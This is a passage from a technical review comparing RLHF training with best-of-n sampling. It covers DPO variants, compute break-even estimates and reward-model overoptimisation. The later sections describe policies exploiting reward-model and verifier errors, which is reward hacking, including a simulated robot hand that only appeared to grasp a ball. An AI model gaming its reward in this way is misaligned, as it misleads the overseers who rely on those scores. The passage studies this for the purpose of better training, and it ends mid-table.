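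To find out why practice differs, they used DPO's loss to train an offline and an online version. The offline version trained on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring as a new pair. Both versions started from the same model and used the same settings and number of steps.

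The online version still had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher across a range of dataset sizes, as judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO.

Swamy and colleagues then tested possible explanations. One was that extra samples merely made optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of training examples with new prompts made almost no difference. Another was that reward models were better at using varied data, but the advantage persisted with a narrow dataset in which all the training responses came from a single model.

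In one comparison, ordinary reward models predicted preferences on unseen pairs better than the reward implied by a DPO policy trained on the same data. They were also better at picking the best of n new responses.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, anyone can check a path by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy needs the right direction at every junction. A reward model can learn a simple rule for judging answers from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best under some simple rule. DPO searches among all policies because its implied reward is built from the policy's own token probabilities, which makes learning that reward as hard as learning to write.

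This explanation predicts that the online advantage will vanish when judging is as hard as writing. They tested it in two ways:

- They cut the task to summaries of two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan. Online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- They rewarded overlap with a human-written reference summary. To judge this, a model would have to know the reference summary for each post, and a model that knew it could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement, although further offline training still helped slightly.

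These are good tests because the explanation could easily have failed them. However, the evidence comes from one family of small models and variations on one summarisation task, and Swamy and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out every other cause. They also did not use PPO, so little can be concluded about it from their results. The improvement came from learning a separate reward model and applying it to the policy's own responses. BoNBoN does both, and Gui and colleagues likewise found that DPO and IPO worked much better on pairs sampled from the model than on pairs from the original datasets. They suggest that the advantage of online methods may even be artificial, since a single batch of such samples can be prepared before training starts.

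### Training a model to be sampled many times

All the methods so far train the model to give a single good answer. This can be the wrong goal if the developer plans to use best-of-n, because such training tends to make the samples alike. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on programming problems. Its chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (*pass@128*) fell from 54.1% to 51.6%.

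*Inference-aware fine-tuning* trains the model for how it will be used. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a program can recognise a correct answer, best-of-n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 16 attempts, raising p from 1% to 2% raises the success rate from 15% to 28%, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds almost nothing. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) therefore multiplies each reinforcement-learning update by the slope of this curve, n(1 − p)^(n−1). For n = 16, the multiplier is 13.8 when p is 1% and 0.0005 when p is 50%. Training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and mostly preserves its varied approaches to easier ones.

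Training can also prepare the policy for a learned reward model's mistakes. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, had a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model write 32 solutions to each maths problem. A learned verifier picked one, and the policy's reward depended on whether that solution was correct. This rewards the policy for writing sets of solutions from which the verifier picks a correct one. Best-of-32 accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, and single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%. Ordinary reinforcement learning against the verifier's scores did poorly, probably because the policy exploited the verifier's errors.

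Chow and colleagues also trained models for tasks where a program can check the answers. On maths, pass@32 rose from 60% to 67%. On a coding benchmark, pass@16 rose from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

Bagirov and colleagues extended the idea to rewards that can take any value, such as the fraction of a program's tests that pass. Their objective, *max@k*, is the average of the highest reward among k samples. To estimate its gradient, the method draws more than k samples, forms every possible group of k, and credits each sample with the sum of the best rewards in the groups it belongs to. Suppose four programs pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of their tests, and k is 2. Dividing each program's total credit by the number of pairs, six, gives 0.28, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.50. After subtracting the average of 0.35, only the perfect program has a positive advantage,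 whereas under ordinary training the program that passes half its tests would also have one.

They also derived an approximate correction for samples from a slightly older policy, so that developers can make several updates per batch. Of the methods tested, training with this correction gave the highest max@128 on four of five coding benchmarks and a close second on the fifth. The improvement over the untrained model ranged from 0.8 percentage points on one benchmark to 9.1 on another. The average reward for a single sample rose on all five.

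Training a model to do well over many samples does not always improve its first answer. When Ousherovitch and Tewari applied their method to supervised fine-tuning on maths problems, pass@64 was 67.6%, against 59.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy on the first attempt was 13.5%, against 15.8%. This 2.3-point drop is not much larger than the statistical error of about 1.6 points on each figure. If the drop is real, developers have to decide before training how many samples each user will get, and so lose some of the freedom best-of-n gives them to choose n for each request.

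## When training costs less than sampling, and what it adds

Training a policy costs a fixed amount once, while best-of-n sampling costs extra on every prompt. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how many prompts the model will answer. The two cost the same at

break-even number of prompts = training compute / extra compute per prompt

This rule assumes that one answer from the trained policy is as good as the best of n answers from the untrained policy. Only an experiment can show which n makes that true.

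### The calculation for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Reinforcement learning therefore took about 5.2 × 10^21 operations, 12 times as many as supervised fine-tuning but 1.6% as many as pretraining.

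Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations for each of the model's parameters. For a model with 175 billion parameters, an answer of 500 tokens takes 1.75 × 10^14 operations. Best-of-16 generates 15 more answers per prompt than a trained policy, which adds about 2.6 × 10^15 operations. Dividing the training compute by this number gives a break-even point of about 2 million prompts. A service that answers 100,000 prompts a day would reach it in about 20 days.

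| n | Extra operations per prompt, in trillions | Prompts to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 175 | 29.6 million |
| 4 | 525 | 9.9 million |
| 16 | 2,625 | 2.0 million |
| 64 | 11,025 | 470,000 |
| 1,000 | 174,825 | 30,000 |

Scoring the answers adds little compute in this case, because the reward model had only 6 billion parameters. Including the scoring lowers the break-even point for best-of-16 to 1.9 million prompts. If the reward model were as large as the policy, scoring an answer would take about as many operations as generating it, which would roughly double the compute needed for sampling.

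The rule also works when a developer knows only how many responses the training used. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the cost of a training update at about 6 operations per parameter per token. Generating a response takes 2, and running the reference model over it takes another 2. Each training response therefore costs about 10, or five times as much as generating an answer of the same length for a user. If training uses S responses, then

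break-even number of prompts ≈ 5 × S / (n − 1)

Model size and answer length cancel out when comparing the compute used for training and sampling. Against best-of-16, training breaks even when the number of prompts answered reaches a third of the number of training responses, so a run with a million responses would break even after about 330,000 prompts. This estimate assumes one update per response, a small reward model and no value model. PPO would need more compute, since it also trains a value model and often makes several updates from each batch.

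For InstructGPT's 256,000 responses, this shortcut gives only 85,000 prompts. The reported training compute is about 23 times what the shortcut implies for 500-token responses. Much of the difference probably comes from the shortcut ignoring the ordinary pretraining text that Ouyang and colleagues mixed into this stage. A developer who has measured the compute of a real run should use that figure instead of the shortcut.

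### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 60 petaflop/s-days is for one successful run, but developers usually try several learning rates and values of β, and some runs fail. If a developer needed ten runs of this size to get one good policy, the break-even point for best-of-16 would rise from 2 million prompts to 20 million.

A developer who improves the reward model every month has to retrain the policy each time, which takes less compute than best-of-n only if the service answers 2 million prompts within that month. With best-of-n, the developer can load the new reward model without retraining the policy.

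Training and best-of-n sampling both need a reward model and can start with the same one, so their initial labelling costs can be the same. Best-of-n selects from the responses of a fixed model, but training moves the policy towards responses that the original comparisons may not cover. The developer may then have to pay for new comparisons.

Operations are also an imperfect measure of money and time. Training with PPO requires several models in memory at once, and processors can sit idle while they wait for long responses. At inference, the server can generate all 16 answers in parallel, so a user need not wait 16 times as long, but Jacobson and colleagues point out that the user still waits for the longest answer in the batch. When the server is full, some answers queue behind others, and the total wait approaches that of generating them one after another.

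A single total doesn't show how developers divide their training compute. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, split it into generating responses, updating the policy and scoring. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with GRPO, keeping total compute roughly constant. For a 3-billion-parameter policy with rewards computed by simple rules, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of their compute on updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning steps, that share was about 44%, because scoring used a substantial part of the budget. Best-of-n needs the same scoring for every user's prompt, so a large reward model increases the compute needed for both RL training and best-of-n.

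### An exchange rate measured on images

n matters more than most of these corrections, since going from best-of-4 to best-of-64 divides the break-even point by 21. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured the n at which the two methods match and called it the *exchange rate*. The study used images and a reward that a program can check, so its numbers do not carry over directly to language models trained on human preferences.

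Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model that makes images from text, with a public version of it trained by reinforcement learning. During training, an object detector determined the reward by checking whether each image had the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The test used 398 new prompts in the same style as the training prompts, such as a request for a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. An image counted as correct only if both a different detector and a vision-language model accepted it.

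By that standard, one image from the trained model was correct for 68.0% of prompts, compared with 41.2% for one image from the base model. Matching the trained model's rate took 7.5 images per prompt from the base model (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0), with a perfect picker choosing among them. A perfect picker finds a correct image whenever there is one, which no real service can do.

With a practical picker, the base model did not match the trained model. Bhatnagar used a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability that each image matched the prompt. Best-of-16 with this picker was correct for 58.8% of prompts, 9.3 percentage points below a single image from the trained model. Doubling the number of images raised this only to 60.3%. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of prompts, so the picker often failed to choose a correct image when there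 was one.

People saw a smaller gap. In one check they accepted 70.4% of the best-of-16 images and 75.9% of the trained model's, a gap of 5.5 points. A second check, with a new random set of images, found a gap of 6.5 points. The automatic judges had made errors in opposite directions:

- The detector was similar to the reward used in training. It accepted 90% of the trained model's correct images but only 79% of the correct best-of-16 images, which exaggerated the benefit of training.
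- The vision-language judge was similar to the picker. It accepted 35% of the wrong best-of-16 images but only 19% of the trained model's wrong images, which hid the benefit of training.

A language model study could easily have the same problem if it used a reward model to train the policy or pick the answers, and a similar model to judge the results.

The average also combined two very different cases. On the 79 prompts that specified one object's position relative to another, people found the trained model 37 to 39 points ahead of best-of-16 with the 8-billion-parameter picker. On the other 319, best-of-16 was about level with the trained model. When people looked through the base model's images themselves, three images were enough to match the trained model on prompts without a position. On prompts with one, they found a correct image among eight only 52% of the time, while a single image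 from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. The number of base-model images needed to match one from the trained model therefore depends heavily on what an application's users ask for.

The results were similar for another base model, FLUX.1-dev, although no people judged its images. Sampling did better on a separate task, writing requested text inside an image. The training reward for that task, a program that reads text, was also good at picking the best image, and picking from 5.6 of the base model's images matched taking one from the trained model.

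Bhatnagar then compared the processor time each approach needs. One image took 1.75 seconds on an A100 GPU, and best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt. Generating one image instead of 16 therefore saves 1,000 GPU-hours after about 134,000 prompts. The trained model reportedly needed about 2,000 GPU-hours of training, which would take about 267,000 prompts to recover. For a newer training method that reportedly needs only 90 hours on faster H100 GPUs, the estimate is about 36,000 prompts. These figures use best-of-16 even though it did not match the trained model's accuracy, so for prompts about position they understate the advantage of training. They overstate it for prompts where three or four images are enough.

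### Whether training finds answers that sampling would miss

If training only makes the base model's good answers more common, a developer could in principle get the same answers by sampling enough times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base and trained models on maths, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. All the training used verifiable rewards.

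The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens to hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

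An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 60% but reduces the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 128 attempts, the base model solves each problem at least once with probabilities of 99.9% and 92.5%, for an average of 96%. The trained model averages about 50%, because it never solves the second problem.

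In maths, a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number, so lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. To check this, Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems the models had solved in a set of school maths questions and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. The base model had solved 25 of these, with at least one sound solution for 24. The trained model had also solved 25, with sound reasoning for 23. In programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible, the base model again caught up with the trained model.

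Changing the training did not remove the effect. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and with each one the trained model's single-attempt accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Generating 32 responses per training prompt instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. This drop is surprising, because a penalty for moving away from the reference model should help preserve the variety of its responses, but they tested only one value of β.

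These results show what the base model can produce, but a developer cannot always use it. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the 128 answers is right, even if nobody could tell which one. In coding, a program can often recognise a correct answer, but a reward model choosing between essays may pick the wrong one. Yue and colleagues chose pass@k to study the limits of the models' abilities and did not present it as a practical alternative to training.

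Other evidence is less favourable to sampling. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, although a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost much of its lead. The test stopped at 16 attempts, too few to rule out that the base models would eventually overtake the trained ones, as base models did in the tests by Yue and colleagues.

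Bhatnagar's results on images support both sides. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the reverse was true for 3. With 1,024 attempts per prompt, the base model solved 10 of those 20. Training had mostly made rare successes common, but some were so rare in the base model that no service would sample enough to find them.

Bhatnagar also tested whether training had only reweighted the base model's outputs. With a pass-or-fail reward, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β) on every prompt. In the experiment, the odds rose about sixfold on average, enough to raise a 10% success rate to 40%. But the increase varied far more between prompts than chance could explain, and a uniform increase would have given an overall accuracy of 61.5%, not the observed 68.0%. The model uses the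 same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts can improve results on certain others by much more than the single-prompt formula implies.

Training with a reward does more than make a model more confident in answers to which it already assigns high probability. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* compared reinforcement learning on a task reward with methods that search for the base model's most probable answers. The search methods sometimes came close to reinforcement learning on easier maths, but on competition problems they did worse than ordinary sampling, while reinforcement learning improved the results. Best-of-n is a stronger alternative than these search methods because it uses the reward to choose an answer.

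Yue and colleagues tested maths models with at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether models trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base models. Bhatnagar cites *ProRL*, a 2025 study in which models trained for longer did solve new problems, and later work in which trained models rarely solved problems that the base model missed in every attempt.

### A task where the crossing is much further away

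Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, reached a very different estimate. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write code that draws a picture from a description. A program first checked that the code produced an image, then the vision model SigLIP scored how well the image matched the text. This reward is automatic but graded, unlike a maths answer, which is either right or wrong.

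Chen and colleagues drew several samples from saved versions of the model and recorded the highest SigLIP score among them. The later versions stayed ahead, though their lead shrank as the number of samples grew. Chen and colleagues extended this trend in a straight line and estimated that an early version would need 10^6 to 10^8 samples to catch up. They contrast this with the 10^2 to 10^3 samples that Yue and colleagues found.

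Drawing a million samples per prompt takes too much compute to be practical. Under the rough rule above, a training run with a million responses would take as much compute as sampling for five prompts. But nobody observed the curves cross, and a small bend in them could move the crossing point by a large factor. The early version had already trained for 30 steps, so the estimate doesn't measure the distance from the original model.

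Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement. A pass-or-fail score can't rise above 100%, so once the trained model solves nearly everything it can solve, the base model can catch up as more samples are drawn. An image's score can keep improving. A good drawing also needs many suitable shapes in the right places, and a model that is poor at each step will rarely get them all right in one sample. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 8.8 out of 100 on a test of combining objects, colours and positions before training, and 60.8 afterwards.

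Like the drawings, answers to everyday questions have degrees of quality, but a supervised chat model usually writes a reasonable answer at the first attempt. Neither study shows at what point training such a model against a reward learned from people's preferences would take less compute than sampling from it.

### Making sampling cheaper

Supporters of sampling can reply that stopping early reduces its cost. Suppose a program draws answers one at a time until one passes a threshold, taking D draws on average. That answer beats an average of 1 − 1/(2D) of what the model would write, while best-of-n beats n/(n + 1). The two are equal when

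D = (n + 1) / 2

Matching best-of-16 therefore takes 8.5 draws on average. The number of extra answers falls from 15 to 7.5, so InstructGPT's break-even point doubles from 2 million prompts to about 4 million. The break-even point doubles for any n, because (n + 1)/2 − 1 is half of n − 1.

Real savings are smaller, because the program has to estimate the threshold for each prompt and users don't want to wait for one answer after another. Jacobson and colleagues simulated their two-batch method with four language models and three reward models trained on preferences. The method matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer answers. The saving would have been 25.0% if the quality of the first batch had been known exactly, and drawing one answer at a time could save up to 48.75%. When they also counted waiting time, the savings ranged from nothing to 28%, depending mainly on how much the server slowed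 with larger batches.

A program can also abandon weak candidates before they are complete. Jacobson and colleagues describe *Speculative Rejection*, which scores partly written answers and drops those that look unpromising. Bhatnagar tried the same idea on images, which the model refines over 40 steps. Stopping all 16 images at step 16 and finishing only the best two matched the accuracy of full best-of-16 with 53% of the compute. However, Bhatnagar picked this setting after seeing the test results. The setting chosen in advance used 31% of the compute but lost 7.2 points of accuracy.

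These methods change the break-even point by a factor of about two at most in the cases above. That could decide between training and sampling for a small service, but not for one that answers hundreds of millions of prompts.

A broader objection is that training becomes less efficient as developers do more of it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord compared charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. On a maths competition, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% when the model had 100 times as much compute to answer, but only from about 33% to 66% when reinforcement learning used 100 times as much. From the slopes of the lines on these charts, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from a 100-fold increase at inference.

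If this ratio held generally, each 100-fold increase in training compute would replace only a tenfold increase in inference compute. The number of prompts needed to save as much compute as training used would therefore grow about tenfold each time. A first round of training could reach that point quickly even if a much larger one did not.

Ord's estimate comes from verifiable rewards and from models that think for longer before giving one answer, not from best-of-n, where attempts cannot build on one another. Ord also explains that reinforcement learning had been worthwhile despite this ratio because developers had started with so little of it that even large increases barely changed total training compute. Ten times as much reinforcement learning for InstructGPT would have raised its total training compute by only about 15%. Extra compute at inference, by contrast, adds to the cost of every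 prompt, so a company cannot recover that cost by serving more users.

### The missing measurement

No experiment described here measures how much sampling compute a given amount of training compute can replace for a current language model trained on a learned preference reward. Nakano and colleagues came closest with WebGPT, but they compared their trained policy with best-of-n sampling at only one value of n, and they used a 2021 version of PPO.

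A better test would start both methods from the same supervised model and use the same reward model. For each of about 1,000 prompts from real users, the trained policy would write one answer and the supervised model would write 1,024. The reward model would pick the best of the first n sampled answers, with n set to 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. People who did not know which method produced each answer would then compare each pick with the trained policy's answer. The exchange rate is the smallest n at which they choose the sampled answer at least half the time. With about 1,070 independent comparisons at each n, the margin of error would be 3 percentage points.

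People have to judge the answers because training and sampling both select for high reward-model scores, and either could exploit the reward model's mistakes. The sampled answers might even get worse as n rises. Their quality could then peak below the trained policy's, and no value of n would match it.

A second comparison would show whether training had added anything new. People would read 16 or more of the supervised model's answers and look for one at least as good as the trained policy's. If they usually found one that the reward model had missed, sampling with a better reward model could match the trained policy. If they rarely found one, the trained policy would be writing better answers than sampling on that scale usually produces. The researchers should report both results separately for different kinds of request, since an average could hide a difference like the one between Bhatnagar's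 prompts with and without positions.

They would also need to record all the compute for training, including scoring, failed runs and any new comparisons. The break-even rule would then be usable. For a model with InstructGPT's compute requirements, training would take less compute than sampling only above about 10 million prompts at an exchange rate of 4, or above 470,000 at a rate of 64. If people preferred the supervised model's first answer to the trained policy's, training would not be worthwhile for any number of prompts.

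## How far a learned reward can be optimised before quality falls

When a developer begins to optimise a reward model's score, by training or by best-of-n sampling, the answers usually improve as the score rises. Past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. It is a case of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

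The break-even calculations for training and sampling assume that more optimisation gives better answers, so they fail beyond that point.

### The first measurement with people

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used PPO with a KL penalty to train models to summarise Reddit posts. To see how far they could optimise against a reward model, they used an early version to train several policies, each with a different penalty weight. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

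Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preferences fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their choices. One of the policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point.

A reward model can predict ordinary choices well and still fail when a policy is optimised against it. The largest of the final reward models agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. But people and existing models had written those summaries, and a policy optimised for high scores writes different ones.

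Stiennon and colleagues found the same problem with ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from policies trained with human feedback. When they used ROUGE to pick the best of n summaries, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with a learned reward model. Overoptimisation can therefore occur with proxies that are not neural networks, and a better proxy can postpone it. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a weak guide to how long it will postpone overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites several evaluations in which this accuracy did not reliably match the quality of the resulting policies.

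### Reward and the square root of the divergence

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that the proxy reward rose during PPO training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They suggest an explanation that applies when the policy has changed only a little.

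For small changes in the response probabilities, the average reward grows in proportion to the change, while the divergence grows with its square. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each, and the better one scores one point more. Moving 5 percentage points of probability to the better response raises the average reward by 0.05 and the divergence by 0.005 nats. Moving 10 points raises them by 0.10 and 0.020 nats, so doubling the gain in reward quadruples the divergence.

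To check a learned reward against a second measure, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other as well. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, across seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The test can miss errors that both reward models share, since both learned from the same kind of data. Crowdworkers also compared versions of the policy from different points in training, and found that it had improved a good deal, but by less than the reward model predicted.

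Part of the difficulty is that good answers are harder to tell apart, so the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy improves and comes to depend on finer distinctions. A later reward model, trained on all the data, picked the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time when the answers came from early models, 70% when they came from best-of-n sampling, and 67% when they came from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

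### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and defined its score as the true reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one this *gold* model scored higher as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

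They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the gold score along the way. The PPO runs had no KL penalty except in one set of experiments. Because reward tends to grow with the square root of the divergence, they measured distance as d = √KL. They set the starting model's gold reward to zero and found that two formulas fitted the results:

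best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimisation reduces it.

Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at

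d = α / (2β)

where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β × ln d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

where the gold reward equals β × d. After the peak, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, or four times the divergence. Reinforcement learning loses it at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

The table uses invented coefficients to show the shape of the curves: α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.7 and β = 0.25 for reinforcement learning.

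| KL, in nats | d | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 36.6 | 6.05 | not feasible | – | 1.51 |
| 100 | 10 | not feasible | – | 1.24 |

With these numbers, a developer using best-of-64 would be well short of the peak. With a worse reward model, best-of-64 could already be past it. If β for best-of-n doubled to 0.4, the peak would move from about 1,400 samples to about 12. The peak for reinforcement learning is even more sensitive, because it depends exponentially on α/β. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 would move it from 37 nats to 148, so a small error in the fit can cause a large error in the predicted stopping point.

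Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. The researchers settled on it after trying several alternatives, and its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting point.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and only β changed, falling as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, though its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons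 gave 0.655.

### What the curves imply for training and sampling

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to reach overoptimisation. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each step builds on the last, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A given divergence can therefore reflect much more optimisation in best-of-n than in reinforcement learning.

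The methods look more alike when their gold scores are compared at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n, but later reached a higher peak. This supports using best-of-n for a small amount of optimisation and reinforcement learning for a larger amount, at least with the PPO settings in these experiments. Best-of-n's gold score also peaked and then declined, which is evidence against sampling being inherently safer.

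A heavier KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, which weakens the usual argument for the penalty. It also made a run settle earlier, much as if the researchers had stopped it at that point. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding about the gold score may depend on their settings. They also could not explain why the implicit limit in PPO, which keeps each policy close to the previous one, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

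Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.001. The divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points and can hardly have affected training. They thought it might be unnecessary.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the larger policy did not appear to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but only because it started from a higher score.

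By contrast, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that more capable policies become better at exploiting a weakness of reward models. They argue that a reward model compresses many human aims into one number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and an invented one, can receive the same score. The 2022 results cover only two policy sizes, which is too little evidence to rule this hypothesis out.

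### What a gold reward model leaves out

An example from the experiment shows how the gold reward can differ from human judgement. The policy had to answer a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, and a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the best of n answers. With n = 10 it picked the correct answer, a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado. This was ordinary overoptimisation, as the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000 it picked a pothole that damages passing vehicles, which had a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

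Gao and colleagues averaged over many questions, so one odd score has little effect on their curves. Such a score does show that their experiment measures how much two models differ. Real labellers can also misjudge what they see, as when a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp a ball, and a proxy can learn their mistakes. The synthetic experiment does not include mistakes of this kind.

The gold and proxy models also had the same GPT-3 architecture and may have shared some errors. If so, a policy could exploit an error that neither score revealed, and true quality would peak earlier than the gold curve suggests. The experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, in which people judged the outputs, supports the general rise and fall but doesn't confirm the exact formulas or coefficient values.

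### Selection on noise

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four kinds, and Gao and colleagues use this division to interpret their curves. The mildest kind is *regressional* Goodhart. If the proxy score equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, a response with a high score is likely to have both a high X and a high Z.

If X and Z both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score c is

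c × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

where Var is the variance. The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of X from X + Z. With equal variances it is one half, so only half of any apparent gain is real. With noise a quarter as variable as the true reward, 80% of the gain is real.

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the true reward X and the noise Z each have a standard deviation of 1, the proxy's standard deviation is 1.41, so best-of-16 raises the proxy score by 2.50 and the true reward by 1.25 on average. The answers still improve, but by less than the 1.77 that a perfect reward model would have given.

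Under this formula, the true reward can never fall as the proxy rises, so something else must cause the decline. The formula can explain why the gold curve starts out less steep than the proxy curve, and Gao and colleagues link it to the coefficient α.

*Causal* Goodhart has similar effects. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model learns to score long answers higher, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative.

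### Rare errors with high scores

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the policy into a region where the relation between proxy and true reward no longer holds. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the reward model's training data. The policy can then write answers longer than any in that data, where the extra length no longer helps.

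*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three outputs. The reference model writes a good answer 49% of the time, a fair one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The bad answer scores highest because it has a feature that the reward model wrongly values.

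This looks like a good reward model. It errs only when the bad answer appears, so when two samples from the reference model differ, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what happens as the penalty weight falls.

| Penalty weight | KL from reference, in nats | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
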